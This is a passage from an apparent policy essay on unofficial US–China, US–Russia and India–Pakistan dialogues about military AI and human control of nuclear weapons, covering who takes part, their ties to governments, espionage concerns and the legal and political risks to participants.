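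The experts came close to unanimity on limiting the automation of nuclear command. Everyone at the workshops was uneasy about automating it fully, because they thought this would be morally wrong and would make an accidental launch much more likely. Boulanin and colleagues therefore suggested that states could ban full automation, or accept an obligation to keep "meaningful human control" of the decision to launch. They conceded that a ban might have to operate without verification, as the Biological Weapons Convention does.

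They published this in June 2020, two years before the United States, Britain and France made their joint commitment and four years before Biden and Xi endorsed human control. In the same report, they suggested restrictions on deepfakes and AI-enabled cyberattacks against nuclear command, similar to two of the pledges that Colin Kahl proposed in 2025. They also called a shared vocabulary a precondition for measures to reduce risk, and the Brookings and Tsinghua teams later spent years trying to develop one.

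The timing of the workshops is therefore consistent with their having influenced policy, but the other evidence for influence is weak. Boulanin and colleagues noted that American military leaders had already said many times that a human must stay in the loop, so officials did not need to get the idea from SIPRI. No one has identified a participant who carried a proposal from these meetings into a government decision.

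### Russia since the invasion of Ukraine

The final report named the official US–Russian talks on strategic stability as one place where the two governments could discuss AI. The United States suspended those talks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Even when experts could still meet unofficially, they then had fewer officials to take their ideas to.

Russian experts still contributed to INHR's recommendations on AI and biology in 2025. As in the US–Chinese dialogue, misuse by outsiders was probably easier to discuss than the countries' own weapons.

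The European Leadership Network, a London-based group that works on European security, has proposed dividing work on AI in nuclear affairs between governments and Track II groups. Governments would concentrate on keeping human control over nuclear systems, while Track II groups would work on technical questions such as how to ensure that human oversight is real. The network also recommended a moratorium on integrating the riskiest AI models until states agree on how to assess their risks. The US State Department's arms control bureau supported the project, so Moscow could easily dismiss it as an American initiative.

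The division of labour makes sense where governments already accept the principle. The experts could then ask whether an officer who confirms a missile warning must see the original sensor readings or can rely on a summary written by software. But Russia has been reluctant to endorse even the principle in texts that others have proposed.

#### Moscow's official position

Boulanin and colleagues cite Russian statements from before the invasion that suggest the leadership valued human control over nuclear weapons. But they also point to Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that could carry a nuclear weapon, and to remarks by President Putin in 2018 implying that Perimeter, the Soviet-era system for automatic retaliation, might be active again. They considered the remarks unsubstantiated.

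Russia did not join the 2022 commitment by the United States, Britain and France, and according to Jake Sullivan it opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. In December 2024, Russia and North Korea cast the only two votes against a UN General Assembly resolution on military AI.

None of this proves that Russia wants a machine to decide on nuclear war. The 2024 resolution dealt with military AI in general, so voting against it did not mean opposing human control of nuclear weapons. Russia may also dislike joining any initiative led by countries that are arming Ukraine. More worryingly, it may want to protect Perimeter and Poseidon from criticism.

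The wording of a pledge would matter for Poseidon. If Russian leaders ordered the drone to attack a port and it then spent several days out of contact, the order would fit the sentence that Biden and Xi agreed, because people had made the decision to use a nuclear weapon. But nobody could intervene while the drone carried out the attack, which is hard to reconcile with the three-power commitment to human involvement in executing such decisions. Russia could therefore accept the narrower Biden-Xi wording without giving up much, and still have a reason to resist the broader three-power wording.

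SIPRI's 2025 paper finds a similar gap among governments more widely. They broadly agree that people should keep control of nuclear decisions but differ over what control requires. Russian experts could usefully explain to foreigners what Moscow would accept as human control, even if they had no chance of changing its position. Such a meeting would be more productive if it discussed a drone out of contact with its operators rather than the principle of human control, which a participant can support without revealing anything.

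### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan already have several agreements meant to prevent a nuclear accident or misunderstanding. Under a 1988 agreement, they promise not to attack each other's nuclear facilities and exchange lists of them every 1 January. In 2005 they upgraded a military hotline and agreed to notify each other of missile tests, and in 2007 they made an agreement on nuclear accidents and unauthorised use. None of these agreements includes verification or was written with AI in mind.

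Indian and Pakistani experts have also met regularly for unofficial talks on security, sometimes with Chinese colleagues. But Topychkanov wrote in 2020 that India, Pakistan and China continued to "skirt around" nuclear weapons and emerging technologies at such meetings. His volume is inconsistent about whether this might change. Its summary describes a regional dialogue on military AI as relatively realistic because other Track II talks had succeeded, while its conclusion states that no joint AI-based measures are expected soon, given relations among the three countries. The pessimistic assessment is more convincing, because talks that avoided emerging technologies are weak evidence that the participants are ready to discuss military AI.

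The Colombo workshop did cover the subject, and its contributors reached different conclusions. Yanitra Kumaraguru, a Sri Lankan lawyer, wanted an international ban on autonomous weapons before countries field them. She also wanted to ban weapons whose operators merely approve the machine's suggestions without understanding the situation. Topychkanov noted that neither India nor Pakistan was interested in a ban and that Kumaraguru had not explained how anyone would verify it.

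An essay by Sanatan Kulshrestha, a retired Indian rear admiral, shows why India was reluctant. India has long borders to guard and faces armed insurgencies, and he thought robotic sentinels could respond to threats with less risk to soldiers. Topychkanov objected that the sentinels' sensors might produce false alarms with no time to check them, and that the other side might see the sentinels' arrival in disputed territory as preparation for an attack.

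An Indian robotic gun on a ridge in Kashmir could mistake a shepherd for an infiltrator and kill him. India's soldiers would be safer because none of them had to stand on the ridge, but Pakistan would see a killing across the Line of Control and could not tell whether an officer had ordered it. If Pakistani troops then destroyed the gun, nobody else would die, which might make both governments more willing to allow such exchanges and then to escalate. Incidents may therefore become more common even though each one puts fewer soldiers at risk.

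Malinda Meegoda, another Sri Lankan contributor, preferred measures that the United States and the Soviet Union had already tried. He wanted India, Pakistan and China to set up centres for exchanging information about nuclear risks and to agree on avoiding incidents at sea, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972. Topychkanov added that the agreement on incidents at sea should cover autonomous weapons. Meegoda argued that the measures should be legally binding, because India and Pakistan find it too easy to neglect political promises. He admitted that even good measures could fail quickly without progress on the border disputes.

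An incidents-at-sea agreement looks like the most promising of these. Naval officers could set distances and signals for drones without agreeing on what counts as autonomous, and each side could see whether the other kept to them. The centres would also cost little, but they would be slow compared with a ballistic missile, which can fly between India and Pakistan in under ten minutes. A message about a false alarm would have to get through almost at once.

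Khan argues that India and Pakistan can reduce the risks from AI without a broad arms control agreement. That is probably right, since both have kept to small measures such as the annual exchange of lists while larger negotiations failed. But Khan's article is one analyst's proposal, not a text that Indians and Pakistanis worked out together. INHR's recommendations on testing weapons are closer to a product of dialogue because Indian experts helped write them, though no Pakistanis did.

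### Why these channels have less to show

The war in Ukraine is the obvious explanation for the lack of results with Russia. A Western expert who proposes cooperating with Moscow on military AI has to explain why Russia should be trusted during the war, and a Russian expert may seem disloyal for discussing weapons with countries that supply Ukraine. American and Chinese experts have had to deal with sanctions and military scares, but not with a war of that scale between one of their countries and a partner of the other.

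But part of the SIPRI process had ended before the invasion. The project had a two-year grant and finished in 2020. The EastWest Institute, which helped run the New York workshop, closed in 2021. Unlike the Brookings and Tsinghua teams, these experts had no regular meetings to preserve when the war began.

Sanctions alone are a weaker explanation. Xiao Qian says American sanctions made the dialogue with China harder, yet it continued. Sanctions on Russia go further and can complicate payments for travel, hotels or research, but organisers could still hold a video call without paying anyone. The sanctions may do more damage indirectly, by making universities and funders nervous about any Russian partner.

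Travel restrictions do not explain much either. Direct flights between Russia and most of Europe stopped in 2022, and India and Pakistan cancelled most visas for each other's citizens in 2025. Experts can still meet in a third country, as the Indians and Pakistanis did in Colombo. They can also meet online, as the Brookings and Tsinghua teams did during the pandemic, although new groups would find it harder to build trust that way, especially if they feared someone was listening.

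Official attitudes seem to matter more. In April 2022 the Russian authorities closed the Carnegie Moscow Center, where Topychkanov had once worked and where Russian experts had published with foreign support. Researchers could infer from the closure how their government might regard foreign partnerships. Russians who keep taking part in these dialogues may then need official approval and have less freedom to say anything beyond official policy.

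The pressure is less overt in South Asia. Topychkanov writes that researchers in India and Pakistan generally avoid exploring how their own countries might come to use nuclear weapons, because others may accuse them of exposing weaknesses. But a useful scenario exercise requires participants to explore that question. If an Indian participant cannot discuss how an Indian warning system might fail, the group will end up discussing accidents in imaginary countries or the dangers of AI in general.

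Official secrecy adds to the problem. Sial found hardly any public writing about AI in nuclear weapon systems. Pakistan has a "fully automated" command support system, a phrase that a foreign reader could easily misunderstand. The system gives leaders a continuous picture of their forces and does not decide whether to launch. Clearing up such a misunderstanding would be a good use of a dialogue, provided the Pakistani expert was allowed to discuss the system.

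India and Pakistan also disagree about who should take part. In 2011 Indian and Pakistani officials told Topychkanov that neither country wanted another state involved in controlling its arsenal. He found Pakistan more interested than India in a nuclear agreement between the two, because India worried more about China than about Pakistan. China showed no interest in exchanging data on nuclear weapons with India. Some Indian authors object to the term "South Asia" in this context because it leaves out China.

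The United States and China could begin with two delegations because each regarded the other as its main competitor in AI. A dialogue between only India and Pakistan would leave out China, the country India most wants to discuss. But China has less reason to attend and is a close partner of Pakistan. Organisers could start with underwater drones in the Indian Ocean, where all three navies operate and could agree on distances and signals without revealing the size of their arsenals.

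## Who takes part, and how close they are to their governments

CISS has published a list of the Chinese team in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, but Brookings does not seem to have published one of the American team. CISS's *China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Interim Report* (2024) lists 17 people and their posts, followed by "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) thanks the American experts as a group. The Americans' names have come out gradually in meeting notices, essays and the 2025 webinar.

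### The two delegations

None of the 17 Chinese members is listed as a serving official, a serving officer or a company employee. Six work at CISS and three more are nonresident fellows there. Xu Weidi and Zhang Ling are retired senior colonels who used to work at China's National Defense University. Liu Chong directs an institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR). Only Liu Wei, who runs a human-computer interaction laboratory at a Beijing telecommunications university, holds a clearly technical post. Most of the others study international relations, law or technology policy.

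Public documents name at least 13 American participants since 2019, and several of them have held senior posts. Colin Kahl was under secretary of defense for policy, and John Allen was a general. Ryan Hass helped run Xi's 2015 state visit to Washington, and David Edelman spent years in a UN group of government experts on cybersecurity. Tucker Hamilton, who co-chaired a session in Munich in 2025, used to be the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, according to CISS. Jackie Kerr, who moderated a session in Bali, worked at the Pentagon's National Defense University.

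| Main post or career | Chinese team, April 2024 | Americans named, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Former civilian official | 0 | 3 |
| Former military officer | 2 | 2 |
| Scholar or think-tank researcher | 12 | 6 |
| Staff of a military university | 0 | 1 |
| Head of a technical laboratory | 1 | 0 |
| Company employee | 0 | 1 |
| Project or research assistant | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 13 |

The Chinese column lists one team at one moment, while the American column lists names from seven years. A Chinese column covering the same period would also include at least Fu Ying, a former vice minister, and Zhu Qichao, a former project lead from a university run by the armed forces. Job titles can also leave out earlier careers in government or engineering. Even so, the American side has relied more on former policymakers, and the Chinese side more on people who study policy and advise policymakers.

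### Ties to Beijing

Fu was a vice foreign minister until 2013. She then chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, and was the committee's vice-chair when the dialogue began in 2019. The congress has little independent power, so her position did not make her a negotiator. But if a serving member of a US congressional committee had led the American team, most people would have called the talks Track 1.5.

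CISS also belongs to a public university and says that it does research commissioned by ministries, including those for foreign affairs, science and technology, and finance (Xiao and colleagues). The ministries for foreign affairs and for science and technology also sent officials to the 2024 Geneva talks, so CISS already had a working relationship with some of the people who would use its advice.

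The three ministries that CISS names do not include the defence ministry. The list may be incomplete, but Qi Haotian's essay in the same collection also suggests some distance from the armed forces. He says the unofficial dialogues have had "tangible policy impact" but still need to overcome bureaucratic barriers before their findings can enter military decision-making. The Chinese experts may therefore find it much easier to reach diplomats than to reach the officers who would use AI in a war.

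A scholar who does commissioned research is not necessarily a government mouthpiece. The RAND Corporation works for the Pentagon, and its researchers often publish conclusions the Pentagon dislikes. But a RAND analyst who falls out with a government client can move to another think tank or talk to Congress and the press, while a Chinese scholar who contradicts settled policy in front of foreigners has far fewer options. AI Safety China describes Chinese experts' published views as separate from official policy but able to shape the debate at home, which is probably true of the CISS team's views too.

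### Ties to Washington

The American participants do not need a ministry's approval, and private foundations pay for their meetings. They can criticise their own president in front of Chinese colleagues, although those who held security clearances must still protect classified information. They also cannot say what Washington will decide next.

Their access also depends on who holds office. Many of a former official's old colleagues leave government when the presidency changes parties. Kahl could expect old colleagues in Biden's Pentagon to take his calls, but Trump's officials have less reason to listen to him. A charity has since paid for Brookings to brief more American officials, which suggests that the organisers thought access could be improved.

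The dialogue has had to cope with this before. Hass reminded the webinar audience that the dialogue began during Trump's first term. But a retired general led it then, and military officers are less closely tied to one party than political appointees are.

China's leadership has not changed since the dialogue began, so a scholar who briefed the foreign ministry in 2020 may still be able to do so. This continuity is useful to the Americans, but it also means that Chinese participants who say the wrong thing have to deal with the same officials for years afterward.

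### The same sentence from two people

How closely a participant's statement reflects government policy depends on the speaker's current ties to the government. Suppose Kahl said, "We would never let software alone decide to fire on a crewed ship." In 2022, when he ran policy at the Pentagon, this would have been close to a statement of US policy. By the Milan round of 2023, it would have been the opinion of a former official who had left that summer and whose colleagues were still in office. Since January 2025, it would have been the opinion of a former official whose party was out of power.

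If a retired Chinese senior colonel says the same thing, he may also be giving his own opinion. He may instead be repeating a line that officials approved before he travelled, which would be good evidence of Chinese policy but no evidence of what he thinks. Or officials may have asked him to try out the idea, knowing they could deny it if the Americans reacted badly. An American who mistakes a private opinion for a trial offer may report a Chinese concession that nobody has made. A Chinese listener can make the same mistake about Kahl by assuming that someone so senior must be carrying a message from his government.

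On the Brookings podcast in July 2026, Edelman called it a cliché among Americans that technology is moving faster than government. But he thought hearing this "out of Beijing" was "a really important statement". He did not identify the Chinese speaker, so outsiders cannot judge whether it was policy or a passing remark.

The participants acknowledge that they cannot speak for their governments. When a journalist asked during the webinar how US and Chinese approaches to military AI differed, nobody answered at first. Jacquelyn Schneider then said that no one in the dialogue could speak directly for either military, according to the Brookings Institution transcript. Lu Chuanying likewise said that he was not representing China in his opinion of artificial general intelligence. A few minutes later, while discussing whether there was an arms race, he described the Chinese side as very restrained.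 That sounded more like a government describing itself than a scholar reporting a finding, though Schneider had also just praised the US government for publishing its policies.

Disagreement among participants from the same side can suggest that they are giving personal opinions rather than their government's position. Chinese experts argue openly about whether AGI is near, and Lu notes in the 2026 collection that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept. They can disagree because they have no official position to defend. Beijing does have a position on autonomous weapons, and the Chinese glossary reproduces the government's working paper on the subject. An American could therefore treat a Chinese participant's remarks about AGI more as personal opinion, and remarks about autonomous weapons more as a guide to policy.

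### Spying and persuasion

Some American officials have long suspected Chinese scholars of gathering information for the state. *The New York Times* reported in April 2019 that US authorities had cancelled or reviewed the visas of up to 30 Chinese scholars and policy experts over the previous year, because the FBI suspected them of links to Chinese intelligence. The first Brookings–Tsinghua round took place six months later.

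Scholars outside China commonly describe CICIR, Liu Chong's employer, as attached to the Ministry of State Security, the country's civilian intelligence service. Its researchers are not necessarily spies, and much of its published work is ordinary policy analysis. But the connection probably means that a report on a round of dialogue could easily reach an intelligence agency.

The damage this would do depends on what the Americans say. They probably have more to learn than to give away about official policy, because the United States has published more of its rules than China has.

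Crisis games are more sensitive because they show each side how the other might react in a real crisis. If a former US under secretary of defense first asks whether any sailors have died in an imaginary collision at sea, then waits six hours before responding, a Chinese military planner might conclude that a real accident need not lead to war, which is the conclusion the organisers hope for. A more aggressive planner might conclude that China would have six hours to act. The Americans learn similar things about the Chinese players, and neither side can control how the other uses what it learns.

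Company staff know things that neither government publishes. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic, for example, could do real harm by describing an unreleased model or explaining how its safeguards fail. The sessions he is known to have led or addressed covered broader topics, such as the prospects of AI firms and how to grade risks, which experts can discuss without revealing technical secrets. Nobody has publicly reported a leak from the dialogue, although a successful one would probably stay secret.

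Critics also complain that Beijing uses these talks to spread its arguments. Some participants do try to persuade Americans. In her 2026 essay, Xiao Qian says that Washington needs "a shift in mindset" and should stop treating China only as a rival in AI. She asks for no comparable change from Beijing, and she cites the Track II dialogues as evidence that China is open to cooperation. That summer, she again made the case for official talks to American readers in *Foreign Policy*.

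The Americans do this too. In its article announcing what the two teams had agreed by April 2024, Brookings also wrote that the United States should work with allies "to broaden support for its vision" of AI risk (Brookings Institution). Trying to persuade the other side is a normal part of talks between policy experts. It would be more worrying if the Americans had started to adopt China's positions, but their published proposals give no sign of that. Kahl's list of eight measures omits China's main demands, such as looser export controls, a promise not to use nuclear weapons first and a central role for the United Nations.

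Funding can strengthen the suspicion. The China-United States Exchange Foundation (CUSEF), based in Hong Kong, supported a Beijing dialogue in December 2025 that covered AI and nuclear security, and the foundation's president moderated several panels. In 2018, the University of Texas at Austin declined the foundation's money after critics, including Senator Ted Cruz, warned of its links to the Chinese government. The Brookings dialogue avoids that objection because its money comes from Australian and American donors. A critic could still point out that Andrew Forrest made his fortune from Fortescue, a mining company that sells most of its iron ore to China, though there is no evidence that this has affected the agenda.

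The best reply to the charge of spying is to accept most of it, because the talks can reassure Beijing only if someone from the Chinese state learns what the Americans said. The former US official in the Thailand series welcomed eavesdroppers for this reason. The argument justifies passing on a message that both governments should hear, such as how the Pentagon reviews its weapons, but not careless talk about a weakness in one of those weapons.

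### The risks of taking part

CISS does not explain why some of its members want to remain anonymous. They may be serving officers or officials, which would make the dialogue closer to Track 1.5 than it appears from the list. They may also work on classified projects or fear trouble at home.

Chinese participants would have reason to fear prosecution for what they say at these meetings. In July 2023 China widened its counter-espionage law to cover documents and data "related to national security and interests", without clearly defining them. A Chinese researcher who tells Americans how a navy tests its drones may believe the information is harmless because it has appeared in a journal, but a prosecutor could disagree. Politics can also change faster than the law, so a meeting that officials encouraged one year may be seen as poor judgement the next.

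Foreigners face risks in China too. In December 2018 the Chinese authorities detained Michael Kovrig, a Canadian analyst and former diplomat who worked for the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, and held him for more than 1,000 days. His case was tied to a dispute over a Chinese executive whom Canada had arrested, but people with his background attend Track II meetings. Meeting in third countries would avoid both this danger and American visa problems, though the organisers have not given either as their reason for doing so.

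Americans run less risk of prison. The 1799 law against private dealings with foreign governments has led to two indictments and no convictions, and a Track II participant who does not try to negotiate for Washington is unlikely to be indicted. Export rules are a more practical concern, because explaining controlled technology to a Chinese citizen can count as exporting it, even in an informal conversation abroad. Published information is generally exempt. Diplomats can easily stay within these rules, but an engineer may need legal advice before explaining how something works.

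The political risk of taking part may be greater than the legal risk. Someone who hopes to return to office may have to answer a Senate committee's questions about years of meetings with Chinese officers and scholars. This is a particular problem for Track II because organizers most want people who may soon be back in government, and those people have the most to lose.

### Engineers and officers

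Xu Yanzi, then at an American technology think tank, and Sun Chenghao of CISS complained in June 2024 that most participants in recent Track II talks on AI were foreign policy and military professionals. They wanted more scientists and people from industry, who could identify technical problems and keep the talks from turning into a geopolitical argument (Xu and Sun). Sun had taken part in such talks himself, and the makeup of his own team, which had one laboratory head and no company staff, supports their criticism.

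The published names suggest that the dialogues also lacked serving officers, a gap Xu and Sun did not mention. The military people on the Chinese list are retired, and no public document describes an American participant as a serving officer.

Engineers and serving officers can raise practical questions that diplomats and scholars would probably think of later, if at all. Suppose the two teams want each navy to notify the other when it changes the software in its armed drones. An engineer would ask whether new code, retraining on new pictures or an updated map counts as a change. Retraining can alter a drone's behaviour a great deal without anyone rewriting the program, so a rule that mentioned only code would miss it. A serving officer would ask who sends the notice in the middle of the night, and whether a ship that is hiding may break radio silence to send it.

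Including engineers may not make the talks less political, though Xu and Sun hope it would. American and Chinese AI companies are competitors, and American chip controls directly affect both. Company experts may understand a model better than any other participant and still want rules that suit their employer.

The organisers have tried several remedies. Sellitto was already taking part in 2023, before Xu and Sun wrote, and Hamilton's experience of testing military AI partly fills both gaps. In May 2026 a CISS podcast brought together Lu Chuanying, another scholar and Fu Hongyu of Alibaba, a Chinese technology company that develops AI models. CISS's *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust* (2026) lists segments on whether Track II is "merely empty talk" and on the first-hand experience industry can bring.

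But Sellitto works on geopolitics and security policy at Anthropic, and Fu Hongyu leads research for Alibaba's technology ethics committee. Companies naturally send employees who are used to talking to governments, so the dialogues have done more to include industry than to include the engineers who build the systems. The three Americans who visited Beijing in April 2026 came closer to what Xu and Sun wanted, because they gave their technical specialist, Karson Elmgren, as large a part as the other two.

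Edelman makes a different case for including companies. He points out that companies and civil society are generally not invited to meetings the UN calls "intergovernmental", although private firms developed much of today's AI. Organizers of an unofficial dialogue can invite anyone they like, so they have less justification for leaving these groups out.

Other formats bring in serving officials. In September 2025 the Minderoo Foundation invited members of the CISS project to a roundtable on military AI in New York, where they met scholars and government representatives from the United States, Britain, Kenya and Denmark, according to CISS (2025). In August 2026 Chinese government agencies and local authorities joined think tanks and the Asia Society, an American organisation, at a Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing. The agenda reported in MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation*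 (2026) ranged from political trust to trade and technology, so AI was only one of the topics. MLex's summary mentions officials only on the Chinese side. Americans at such a meeting might hear Beijing's position directly but could offer only their private opinions.

Publishing the names of participants would be easier than any of this. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) lists the members of both delegations to its dialogue on the digital economy, so readers can check who supported the recommendations and whom they work for. The military AI teams could name everyone who agreed to be named, and state how many others took part and whether any were serving officials or officers. CISS's phrase "a few important team members" doesn't give the number or say whether any were serving officials or officers.
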